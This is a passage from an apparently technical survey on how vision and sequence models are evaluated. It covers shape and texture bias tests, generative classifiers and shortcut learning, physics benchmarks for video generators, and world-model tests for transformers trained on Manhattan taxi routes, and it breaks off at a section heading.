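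Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise this objection and add that the measures themselves can't settle it. Moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers both shape measures, although the picture still obviously shows the same thing. They propose comparing alterations by how much harder they make it to tell the categories apart. Their method describes each picture by its patterns at several scales, using fixed formulas and no neural network, and finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures. It then computes

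J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories)

for the unaltered pictures and again for the altered ones. The damage is 1 − J_altered / J_unaltered, so 0 means that the categories are as separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them smoothly to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They then compared the effects of blurring and warping where the damage was similar. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

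The matching probably did not produce this reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations, and at one representative pair of strengths, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already did worse with the blur than with the warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with the blur and 72% with the warping. Some of the loss with the blur may come from damage to shape, because blur also softens contours. At that strength it cut one of the shape measures to 0.57, compared with 0.86 for the bilateral filter.

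The damage index also has a problem, because it finds the best separating combinations using the same 800 pictures on which it then measures separation, with up to 512 numbers for each picture. With so many numbers and so few pictures, some of the separation will be due to chance, and almost any change to the pictures will destroy that part. The index therefore probably reflects both lost information about the category and distance from the original. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions hold only for the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they used. Their objection to comparing unmatched losses does not depend on the index, and it applies to any test that removes two different things to find out which mattered more.

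### Showing one cue by itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the conflict test for measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of hybrids and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that recognises them in 80% and 20%, although the first can barely use either cue. A rise in shape bias may also mean only that a network has become worse at recognising texture.

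The list of permitted answers can also change the result. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the conflict test considers only the 16 categories in the experiment. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for a cat-shaped hybrid, and rabbits aren't on the list, the test records a correct answer for shape. Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy on the hybrids was 4% for shape with all labels allowed and 20% with the short list. For texture, it was 21% and 30%. The short list raises ResNet-50's shape bias by only three or four points, to 22%, but lowers that of InceptionV3, another CNN, from 56% to 50%, which removes its slight preference for shape.

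People also have trouble seeing what the hybrids are supposed to contain. When 22 people had to name both the shape and the texture, they got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right. Their agreement on the textures was only 0.29 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that many hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, but their score excludes the answers that would show this difficulty.

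The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, drops the hybrids and shows one cue at a time. Its shape pictures are white contours on a black background, drawn from ten classes with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses. Its texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object, drawn from ten classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. There are 300 source images for each class. The score for shape is

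shape sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i,

where N is the number of shape pictures and r_i is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking for picture i. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Texture sensitivity works in the same way, and one can still calculate a preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two.

On this test, the standard ResNet-50 has nearly equal sensitivity to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), rather than the strong texture bias reported in 2018. Separate scores are useful because a network can have a higher shape bias without being more sensitive to shape. This can happen with adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. The network with the strongest adversarial training that Kim and colleagues tested has a shape bias of 74% on the old hybrids, but its shape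 sensitivity is only 0.43 and its texture sensitivity is 0.50, both lower than the standard network's.

The tie deserves less weight because the scores come from different classes, such as hourglasses and strawberries. Kim and colleagues picked classes that people find easy to recognise from one of the cues, and a different choice could have shifted the result either way. When they added classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the differences they had expected between training methods mostly disappeared. People agreed much better on the new pictures (a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture), but they had only one cue to name in each, which is easier. Contours on a black background also raise the same problem as the edge drawings from 2018. CNNs put the correct label first for 46% of those drawings on average, while people choosing from a short list got 99% right. Some of that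 gap may come from the unfamiliar style.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the removal test, which they think takes too little account of fine texture and still depends on ratios. They ran it on ResNet-50s trained in ways that should, in their view, favour shape. It showed no significant shift for networks trained on pictures with distorted textures or networks that had learned to treat altered copies of a picture as the same. It did show a shift after adversarial training, where they expected none. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result in each case.

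The complaint about ratios has limited force here because Burgert and colleagues report the loss for each cue separately. Their networks also all labelled between 86% and 95% of the original pictures correctly, so networks with equal percentages can't differ greatly in ability. The missing shifts are more interesting, but they count against the removal test only if that test should measure preference. Training on distorted textures may help a network classify all kinds of damaged pictures. It would then lose less accuracy both when texture is removed and when shape is disrupted, and the balance between the two losses might not change.

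### The same pieces, a different animal

None of these tests isolates the arrangement of the whole object. Shuffling squares creates false edges, and a contour drawing of an hourglass still contains local curves that help identify it. Doshi and colleagues avoid these problems with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, one set of pieces forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

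A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, generated each pair. At each step, the program calculates one correction that would make the picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies both. The set has 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal, all in the style of a painting with a simple black texture on grey.

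The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing among nine animals gets both right 1/9 × 1/9 of the time, or about 1.2%. A network that used the pieces but ignored their arrangement would give both pictures the same label, so it would always get at least one wrong and score zero. Making a network worse at texture can by itself raise its shape bias, but not its configural shape score.

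The scores for 86 networks ranged from almost zero to nearly the human level. The best scores came from three families of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Two of them, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, are trained on captioned images, and the third, DINOv2, is trained on unlabelled images. One SigLIP network got 78% of the pairs right, and one DINOv2 network got 61%. A transformer trained on ordinary labels got only 24%, although it was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the SigLIP network. ResNet-50 got 17%.

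Scoring by pairs makes weak networks look weaker than they are. If a network's successes on the two pictures were independent, getting 17% of pairs right would mean getting about 41% of single pictures right, and 78% of pairs would mean about 88% of single pictures. ResNet-50 may also have lost some pairs because it is bad at paintings in general. It still got 12 of the 72 pairs right, whereas guessing would produce one, so the score doesn't show that ResNet-50 is insensitive to arrangement.

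Doshi and colleagues used three BagNets to check whether a network could pass by using only the joins, where neighbouring pieces form new local patterns. BagNets can detect these patterns but can't relate distant parts of the picture. Each got between one and four pairs right, so the patterns at the joins are unlikely to explain scores of 60% or more.

Across the 86 networks, the configural score had a correlation of 0.64 with a version of shape bias that corrects for accuracy on shape, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. But training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raise shape bias a lot and raise the configural score little or not at all. Training on repainted and ordinary pictures together does improve a ResNet-50's sensitivity to contours, from 0.56 to 0.73 by Kim and colleagues' measure. Such training probably teaches a network more about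 pieces of outline than about how the pieces fit together.

The configural score is also more closely related to the problem of cows on grass. Its correlation with a measure of how much networks rely on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The networks differed in design, training method and amount of data, so these correlations don't show that greater sensitivity to arrangement makes a network rely less on the background.

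### One network, several verdicts

The table below compares three networks' results on the tests. The figures for hybrids come from Kim and colleagues, who repeated the conflict test with the short list of labels. A dash means the experiments described here give no figure.

| | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | BagNet with 33-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on hybrids | 22% | 21% | 6% |
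| Accuracy kept without texture | 80% | 87% | – |
| Accuracy kept with local shape disrupted | 28% | 62% | – |
| Sensitivity to shape alone | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Sensitivity to texture alone | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Anagram pairs with both right | 17% | – | 6% |

Modern training did not change ResNet-50's preference, but it made the network better at using each cue alone and less dependent on either. These two changes are consistent, because a network that can manage with one cue loses less when the other is missing. Someone who ran only the conflict test would have concluded that the training had no effect.

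"CNNs are biased towards texture" is a fair summary of what many ImageNet networks do with hybrid images, whose shape and texture conflict, but not of which cues they need or what they can recognise. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network may still encode shape even when texture decides the label.

The choice of test depends on what images the classifier will be given. If a farm's cow detector might be given an image of a sofa with a cowhide print, the conflict test is relevant, because the image combines a cow's texture with a sofa's shape. Cows covered in mud call for a removal test that takes away texture. A road sign with the black outline of a cow calls for a test of shape alone. If the detector has to distinguish a standing cow from a pile of hides, it must represent how the parts fit together, which the anagrams test.

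## Testing image generators on ordinary and extreme cases

An image generator has to fill in every part of a picture, so a realistic cow seems to be better evidence than the label "cow" that a network has learned about cows. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tester asks for an ordinary cow, a cow somewhere unusual, or the most cow-like picture possible, because a network may do well on one of these and badly on another. In 2022, a public argument about generated faces centered on the difference between these kinds of request.

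### The most face-like image

The argument began with Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists possible flaws in the case that superhuman AI would threaten human survival. One step in that case is that human values are fragile, meaning that a system that learned them with a small part missing would pursue something terrible. Grace pointed out that one could call faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet networks trained to imitate faces don't leave out the nose. If networks can learn something that complicated without losing an important part, perhaps they can learn values too.

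Her examples were portraits from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks. The discriminator learns to tell photographs from generated pictures, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator labels as photographs.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that networks can learn what a face is, but objected that the most face-like image possible, by a network's standard, would not look much like a human face. Other commenters answered that people create face images by sampling from a generator, which produces typical faces without searching for the highest score.

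Sampling starts with random numbers, which the generator turns into a picture x. If training has worked, each kind of face appears about as often as it does in the training photographs:

x ~ p(x | face).

Maximising starts with any picture and adjusts its pixels, step by step, to raise the score s that a classifier or discriminator gives it for being a face:

x* = argmax s(x).

Samples stay close to the training photographs, while the search can reach any arrangement of pixels. Training corrects the score only on photographs and generated pictures, which are a tiny fraction of those arrangements. Some other arrangement may have no nose and still score higher than any real face.

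Even a perfect classifier might give its highest score to a strange picture. Suppose 99.9% of portrait-like pictures show a face and the rest show mannequins, while one bizarre kind of picture turns up once in a billion but always shows a face. The classifier should give the bizarre kind a higher probability of showing a face, although a sampler would almost never produce it.

A run of good samples shows that the generator can reproduce common cases. If 1,000 random faces all look right, a failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely. But a generator that gets one face in a million wrong would pass the same test 99.9% of the time. One critic of the face analogy expected roughly that error rate. It hardly matters for portraits, but it could matter a great deal where a single mistake would do serious harm.

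If the image with the highest face score looked human, it would be stronger evidence that the network represents faces well, because it would show that the score tracks faces even in images unlike the training data. A strange-looking image is harder to interpret. One commenter guessed that a picture optimised to excite a person's face-detection circuits would look strange too. If so, a network that represents faces well is about as likely to give a strange image its highest score as one that represents them poorly, so the result is little evidence either way.

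The exchange contained more predictions than experiments. One commenter who expected a nonhuman image admitted to not having tried the search. Another described a case between ordinary and extreme, in which the generator gets zeros instead of random numbers and still produces a normal face. Zero is the most probable value of each number, but an input of all zeros is not typical. With 512 numbers from a standard normal distribution, for example, the average squared distance from the all-zero input is 512, so a random draw practically never lands near it. The normal face shows that the generator can work on one atypical input, but not what happens when a program maximizes a face score.

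The digit experiments by Golan and colleagues come closer. People usually couldn't recognise the images designed to make two label-only classifiers disagree, which supports Soares's prediction for networks that have learned only to label. The generative network matched people's judgments better, so extreme images may be less strange for some kinds of network than for others.

The remaining disagreement was about how a network would be used. One commenter argued that someone who wants a very good essay needs a standard of quality that still works on the highest-scoring essays, and that the ability to write typical essays is no substitute. Grace's faces are good evidence about networks that imitate examples, but weak evidence about networks whose scores another program will try to maximise.

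### Turning a generator into a classifier

A generator can be turned into a classifier and tested on the same conflict items as an ordinary classifier. There is reason to expect the two to behave differently, because they are trained differently. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. Once it can get the right label for most pictures from the background, the loss on those pictures is close to zero and they hardly change the weights any more. A generator that makes pictures to fit a label learns p(x | y), and its loss covers the whole picture, so a shapeless cow would add to the loss even if the grass under it were perfect.

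Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether this protects a classifier from shortcuts. They applied Bayes' rule, as McCoy and colleagues did to ciphers, and chose the label with the highest p(x | y) × p(y). A diffusion model doesn't give p(x | y) directly, but its skill at removing noise can stand in for it:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
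2. Run the model once with each label, such as "water bird" and "land bird", to predict what noise was added.
3. Repeat with other noise, in other amounts, and average the squared error for each label.
4. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

This works because a fitting label helps the model separate the bird from the noise.

One of the datasets, Waterbirds, is a standard version of the cow-on-the-beach test. It shows water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Testers report a classifier's accuracy on its worst group, which is the combination of bird and background it gets wrong most often. A classifier with standard training got 88.8% right on an in-distribution test and 32.2% in its worst group. The generative classifier got 96.8% and 79.4%.

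The table gives percent accuracy on all five datasets. The hard test uses the worst group for every dataset except Camelyon and FMoW. For Camelyon, it uses slides from a hospital absent from the training data, and for FMoW, it uses the worst region in images from a different period. "Best alternative" is the best of three training methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

| | In-distribution: standard | In-distribution: generative | Hard test: standard | Hard test: best alternative | Hard test: generative |
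|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (cancer in tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on every hard test, but its margin varied widely. In CelebA, the proxy is gender because the collection contains few blond men. Rebalancing the training data there did almost as well as using the generative classifier. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8 points in the worst group but lost 11 points on the in-distribution test.

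The diffusion model's size does not seem to explain its results on images. It had 395 million weights, while the smallest of the ordinary classifiers, a ResNet-50, had 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak removed the difference in size by training the same language model in three ways. It got 35.7% in the worst group after learning to predict the label from the comment, and 35.4% after learning to predict the words of the comment as well. When it learned to predict the words from the label, it got 61.4%. The gain therefore came from making the text depend on the label and then choosing the label that best fits the whole text, rather than from learning to generate text alone.

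They also measured how much each training example influenced the weight updates. The influence of examples on which the proxy works soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one, as one would expect if the generative classifier could still learn about the core feature from those examples.

### When the advantage disappears

A generator that has learned both the bird and the background may give them different weights when it classifies. To find out what determines the weights, Li, Kumar and Pathak built an artificial dataset in which each label is +1 or −1. The core feature equals the label plus random variation with standard deviation σ. The proxy feature has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and another 1,024 features are pure noise. The researchers compared logistic regression, which learns p(y | x), with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method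 that models each label's examples with a normal distribution.

With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone almost never gives the wrong answer. The generative method put almost no weight on the proxy after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression kept relying on the proxy until it had thousands. With σ = 0.6, the core feature alone is wrong about 5% of the time, though it is still more reliable than the proxy. In this setting, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both in distribution and on the items where the core feature and proxy conflict. It also did worse on both measures when the noise features varied little, because logistic regression then had less noise to overfit.

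Generative classifiers thus have an inductive bias toward features that vary little among examples with the same label, meaning that they favor rules based on those features when several rules fit the data. Core features often vary little, but proxies can too. If one camera took all the cow pictures and left the same mark on each, the mark would vary less than the cows' outlines, and a generative classifier could well rely on it. The diffusion method is also slow because it needs many runs for every possible label, which Li, Kumar and Pathak consider impractical for ordinary use.

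An earlier experiment had suggested that generators rely on different features. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three large text-to-image models into classifiers and tested them on the hybrids from the conflict test. Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Google's Parti 92%, about as high as people's and far above the standard ResNet-50's.

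Noise may account for much of that gap, because it hides fine texture more than outlines. Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on pictures with the kind of noise that diffusion models use, and its shape bias rose to 78% although it never learned to generate anything. However, it was less accurate than the standard network across 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures, scoring 43% compared with 56%. Resolution may also matter, since Imagen worked with pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, which contain little fine texture. Neither explanation fits Parti, which handles larger pictures and generates them piece by piece without diffusion noise. Its training data, its language component or the generative training itself may have contributed.

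According to Jaini and colleagues, text-to-image models of that time could draw cows on beaches, so the models had not learned to associate cows only with grass. But all three models were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and they also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. Perhaps both failures arose because photographs of upside-down dogs are rare. Whatever the cause, asking the models to draw upright dogs would not have exposed the problem, however many realistic ones they produced.

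### Lines and shadows

The loss of an image generator adds up errors across the whole picture, so a generator can get nearly all of it right and still break a rule that connects distant parts. In a photograph of a room, parallel edges converge on a vanishing point, and shadows are consistent with the position of the lamp. A shadow that points the wrong way changes few pixels and may look natural by itself. Perspective and shadows are therefore good tests of whether a generator has learned more than what small areas of a photograph look like.

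Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, generated pictures from the captions of real photographs, so that both sets had similar subjects. They then trained a ResNet-50 on the pixels to distinguish the two sets, and kept the pictures that it misclassified or could only guess at. This removed pictures with obvious flaws in colour or fine detail.

Three more classifiers then had to tell real pictures from generated ones without seeing any pixels. One received only the straight lines in the picture, another a perspective map showing how each point lies in relation to the horizon and the vanishing points, and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows. Across all the tests, their AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random photograph, so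 guessing gives 0.5. On the pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than guessing, the line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the perspective classifier scored 0.84 for outdoor scenes.

These results show that the geometry of the generated pictures differed from that of photographs, but different geometry is not always wrong. A generator that favoured tidy, symmetrical rooms would produce different pictures from photographers without breaking any rule of perspective. Simple statistics about lines and shadows were in fact enough to tell the two kinds of picture apart more often than chance, though the trained classifiers did better. Some pictures did contain clear errors. For example, heat maps of the areas that most influenced the shadow classifier highlighted two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources.

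Classifiers trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky, also worked on pictures from four others. They failed on pictures from DeepFloyd, although a classifier trained on DeepFloyd's pictures could detect them. Classifiers that had learned the rules of perspective should have caught violations by any generator, so the Kandinsky classifiers had probably learned, at least partly, patterns typical of a particular group of generators.

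Sarkar and colleagues speculated that better geometry would require a new kind of generator, not just more data. All the generators they tested date from 2023, so the results can't show whether they were right. The errors also don't show that those networks lacked information about three-dimensional space, since other researchers have found depth encoded inside similar generators.

### What happens next in a video

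With video, unlike still pictures, a tester can check how a model continues a scene. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, using simulated objects that obey classical mechanics. They reported that, in new situations, their models imitated the most similar training example and gave priority to colour, then size, then velocity and lastly shape. A blue ball is a conflict item for a model trained on red balls and blue squares, because its colour matches the squares and its shape matches the balls. Given the reported ordering, the model would be more likely to turn the ball into a square than to turn it red.

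Real scenes don't come with a list of features to vary, so some testers instead compare the generated video with a recording of what actually happened. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test, Physics-IQ, and found almost no relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched the physics. The test uses 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. A typical model receives one frame and a description, and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the two videos, and measures how far their pixels differ.

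Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) reviewed the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found problems that had little to do with physics. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear descriptions, and 59 contained movement that wasn't part of the experiment. One description had a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when in fact the brush itself rotated. Another described a stationary rubber duck on a table, and a model added a hand that reached in and touched it. The hand would have lowered the model's score, even though the duck's physics may have been fine.

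They rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and gave each video its own score:

score = ¼ × [min(1, r_pixel / v_pixel) + Σ min(1, v_k / r_k)].

Here v compares the generated video with the first take of the experiment, and r compares the second take with the first. The sum covers three measures of how well the movement overlaps. Pixel difference measures error, so its ratio is inverted. The result is multiplied by 100, and a score of 100 means that the generated video matches the recording at least as well as a real repetition of the experiment.

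The table shows the average scores of six models before and after all three changes.

| | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Better descriptions alone doubled Sora 2's score on the original scale, from 12.7 to 25.3, mainly because the camera no longer moved when it should have stayed still. Wan 2.2 lost first place partly because its score fell more than any other model's once the recordings no longer contained stray movement. Some of its lead had therefore come from matching movement that wasn't part of the experiments.

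All six models score far below a real second take, but a score of 33 does not mean that a model gets a third of the physics right, because a video can obey the laws of physics and still match the recording badly. In one test, a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck. A single frame doesn't show how fast the ball is rolling, and the original description didn't indicate its speed either. In one generated video the ball stopped, as a slow ball could, but this matched the recording badly. The revised description states that the ball hits the duck, which removes that ambiguity but leaves smaller ones, such as exactly when it does so.

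*WorldModelBench* (2025) checks videos for broken physical rules instead of comparing them with recordings. It gives one point for each of five requirements: objects don't start moving without a force, objects don't deform irregularly, objects don't pass through each other, liquids flow naturally, and nothing defies gravity. The slow ball would pass, but so would a video in which the ball never leaves the pipe and the duck doesn't move, so a model could score well by generating scenes in which very little happens. Another benchmark, Morpheus, extracts an object's path and checks whether quantities such as energy are conserved. This test is more exact for a swinging weight, but it doesn't work for a splash.

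Video generation can also do better than these six models. When Rädsch and colleagues wrote in mid-2026, the best score on the original Physics-IQ was 62.6, from a method that uses a second model to improve the physics while the video is being made. Their own results for Sora 2 varied widely. It scored 42.8 on the original test in a single run in October 2025, close to its release, but averaged 12.7 with the same descriptions in April 2026. OpenAI was still offering the model under the same name, so a score for a model that runs on a company's servers should be reported with the date of the test as well as the model's name.

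## Testing a sequence model for a map or a set of rules

Researchers can test a sequence model, a generative model that continues a list one item at a time, on lists of chess moves or of turns in a city with a known street map. Each move or turn is either legal or illegal, whereas a generated video is harder to judge, partly because many different videos could be right. In the city test, the model trains on lists such as "north, east, east" without access to the map. If it continues them correctly, it may have learned a world model, an internal stand-in for the states of a domain and the rules by which they change, or it may have learned only which items tend to follow which.

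In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat a map or a set of rules as a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that takes a state and a move and either gives the next state or classifies the move as illegal. For a taxi, the state is its current intersection and its destination. A sequence model recovers the automaton if, after every legal sequence of moves, it can produce all the legal continuations and no others. This definition concerns only outputs, so meeting or failing it does not establish what the model is like inside.

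If a model always gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one, it recovers the automaton completely, because a continuation is a series of next moves. Earlier testers therefore checked whether a model's next moves were legal. But a model can be right about the next move nearly all the time while ignoring the state.

### A model that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which getting four in a row doesn't win. Players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. Suppose the columns are 1,000 disks high and a model gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the previous moves were.

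Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards. On 1,000⁷ of them no column is full, and any move is legal. The model is therefore certain to name a legal move on

(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

of all boards, without using any information about them.

Two boards may differ in ways that affect which moves are legal only much later. For example, all seven moves are legal both on an empty board and on a board with a single disk in the first column. The only difference is that the first column has room for 1,000 disks on the empty board and 999 more on the other. The shortest continuation that is legal from one board and illegal from the other is therefore 1,000 moves long.

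Such continuations matter because, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, two states differ only if some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues use "boundary" for the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. When every continuation in the boundary is long, checking one move at a time can't show whether a model distinguishes the two states.

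### Same state, different state

The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same state, such as two routes that reach the same corner and have the same final destination. The same continuations are legal after both lists, so a model makes an error if it accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different states and checks whether the model's outputs differ where the legal continuations differ.

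The true boundary contains the shortest continuations that are really legal after list 1 and illegal after list 2. The model's boundary contains the shortest continuations that the model accepts after list 1 and rejects after list 2. Two scores compare them:

recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after list 1 and rejects after list 2

precision = share of the model's boundary that is really legal after list 1 and illegal after list 2.

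If the true boundary has four continuations and the model separates the lists on one of them, recall is 0.25. If the model's own boundary has five continuations and two of them are real differences, precision is 0.4. For a compression pair, the true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

The Connect-4 model that ignores the board passes every compression pair because it treats all lists of moves alike, but its recall is 0 on every distinction pair. A model that memorised each list separately could fail the compression pairs and pass the distinction pairs, so a tester needs both tests.

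Trained networks give every move at least a tiny probability, so a tester has to decide how much probability counts as accepting a move. Vafa and colleagues mainly used a threshold of 0.01 for each move in the continuation. They couldn't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sampled 30 from the network after list 1 and checked whether it also accepted them after list 2. The pair of lists failed if the network rejected any of the 30.

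### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The largest experiment used New York taxi rides from early 2014. The map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination, the turns and an end marker.

The study used three collections of routes. The first had the shortest path for each ride (2.9 million routes), the second had shortest paths computed after adding random delays to the streets (31 million), and the third had random walks, which chose each turn at random from the legal ones (91 million). The study trained transformers on each collection. These networks process each item in a list using information from all the earlier ones. The best network for shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the best for the other collections had 1.5 billion.

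The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Given new pairs of start and destination, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. The table gives their results on the new tests and on the two older ones, which check whether the next turn is legal and whether a probe can identify the current intersection.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
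|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. An untrained network predicted a legal turn 3% of the time, and a probe identified the correct intersection from it 10% of the time.

The distinction scores of the two shortest-path networks are hard to interpret. A network that imitates shortest paths perfectly will give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts that turn as rejected. Some of the low recall may therefore come from the kind of route the network learned to imitate rather than from a poor representation of the streets. The random-walk network doesn't have this problem because every legal turn was common in its training data.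 However, its near-perfect scores came from random pairs of states, and most such pairs probably differ within a few turns, so pairs of nearly identical street corners would have been a harder test.

The compression score of 0.50 may reflect only rare mismatches. The test checks thirty continuations of about 70 turns each for every pair, so it has about 2,100 chances to find one. If mismatches were independent, a rate of one in 3,000 turns would be enough to fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, the random-walk network passed every pair.

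The scores also depend on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network's compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.46 with 0.01 and 0.79 with 0.0001. At 0.0001 it still scored 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for recall. Lowering the threshold to 0.000001 raised compression to 0.99 but cut recall to 0.11, because the network accepted so many continuations that it resembled the Connect-4 model. As Vafa and colleagues point out, no threshold gives any of the networks perfect scores on every measure, but a report of the 0.50 compression score should also give its threshold of 0.01.

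### Forcing a detour

In a detour test, the network plans a route turn by turn, and at random moments the tester replaces its turn with another legal one from which the destination can still be reached. A network that tracks its position on an accurate map should be able to find a new route. The test needs no threshold for deciding which turns the network accepts. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid when the replacement turns were chosen at random.

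| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path network rarely completed a valid route after a detour. Its routes averaged about 38 turns, so when the tester replaced 1% of turns, roughly 68% of routes would have had no replacement, and almost exactly that share stayed valid. The detours were also unlike anything in its training data, which contained only shortest paths. The random-walk network was trained on routes that wandered all over the map, and it failed often only when the tester replaced most of the turns. When the tester replaced 75% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 51% of its routes were still valid.

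Vafa and colleagues regard the match between detour results and their other scores as support for the new tests, but later results complicate this. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data, because performance hadn't settled after the single pass used in 2024. With ordinary training, compression was 0.65, and when three quarters of turns were replaced at random, 85% of routes were valid. A network that learned to predict several turns jointly scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87% of its routes were valid. Adding a training goal of predicting the network's own next internal state gave the best compression, 0.71, and 95% valid routes. Short training therefore probably caused some of the 2024 failures, and a low compression score doesn't always mean trouble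 with detours.

### The map that the routes imply

To show what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. A program followed 6,400 generated routes through the real intersections. It drew the real street for each legal turn and added a false street for each illegal one, choosing the false street that made as many of the later turns as possible legal. The intersections stayed in their real places, and limits on the length and number of streets restricted what the program could add.

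In the map from the random-walk network, some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to pass over the streets they crossed.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had the right map and only made occasional random errors. They took correct routes and changed the label of a random turn in a fifth of them, the same share as the network's invalid routes. The map drawn from this set was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes, so the network's errors weren't just random errors of that kind.

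However, the control covers only one kind of error. Changing a label doesn't move the car, so all the later turns still fit its true position, and the program can repair the route with a short false street to the next corner. If a network has an accurate map but loses track of where the car is, its later turns will fit the mistaken position. The program would then tend to draw a street from the car's real position to the mistaken one, across whatever lies between, so a network with an accurate map could also produce flyovers.

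### Expert games and random games

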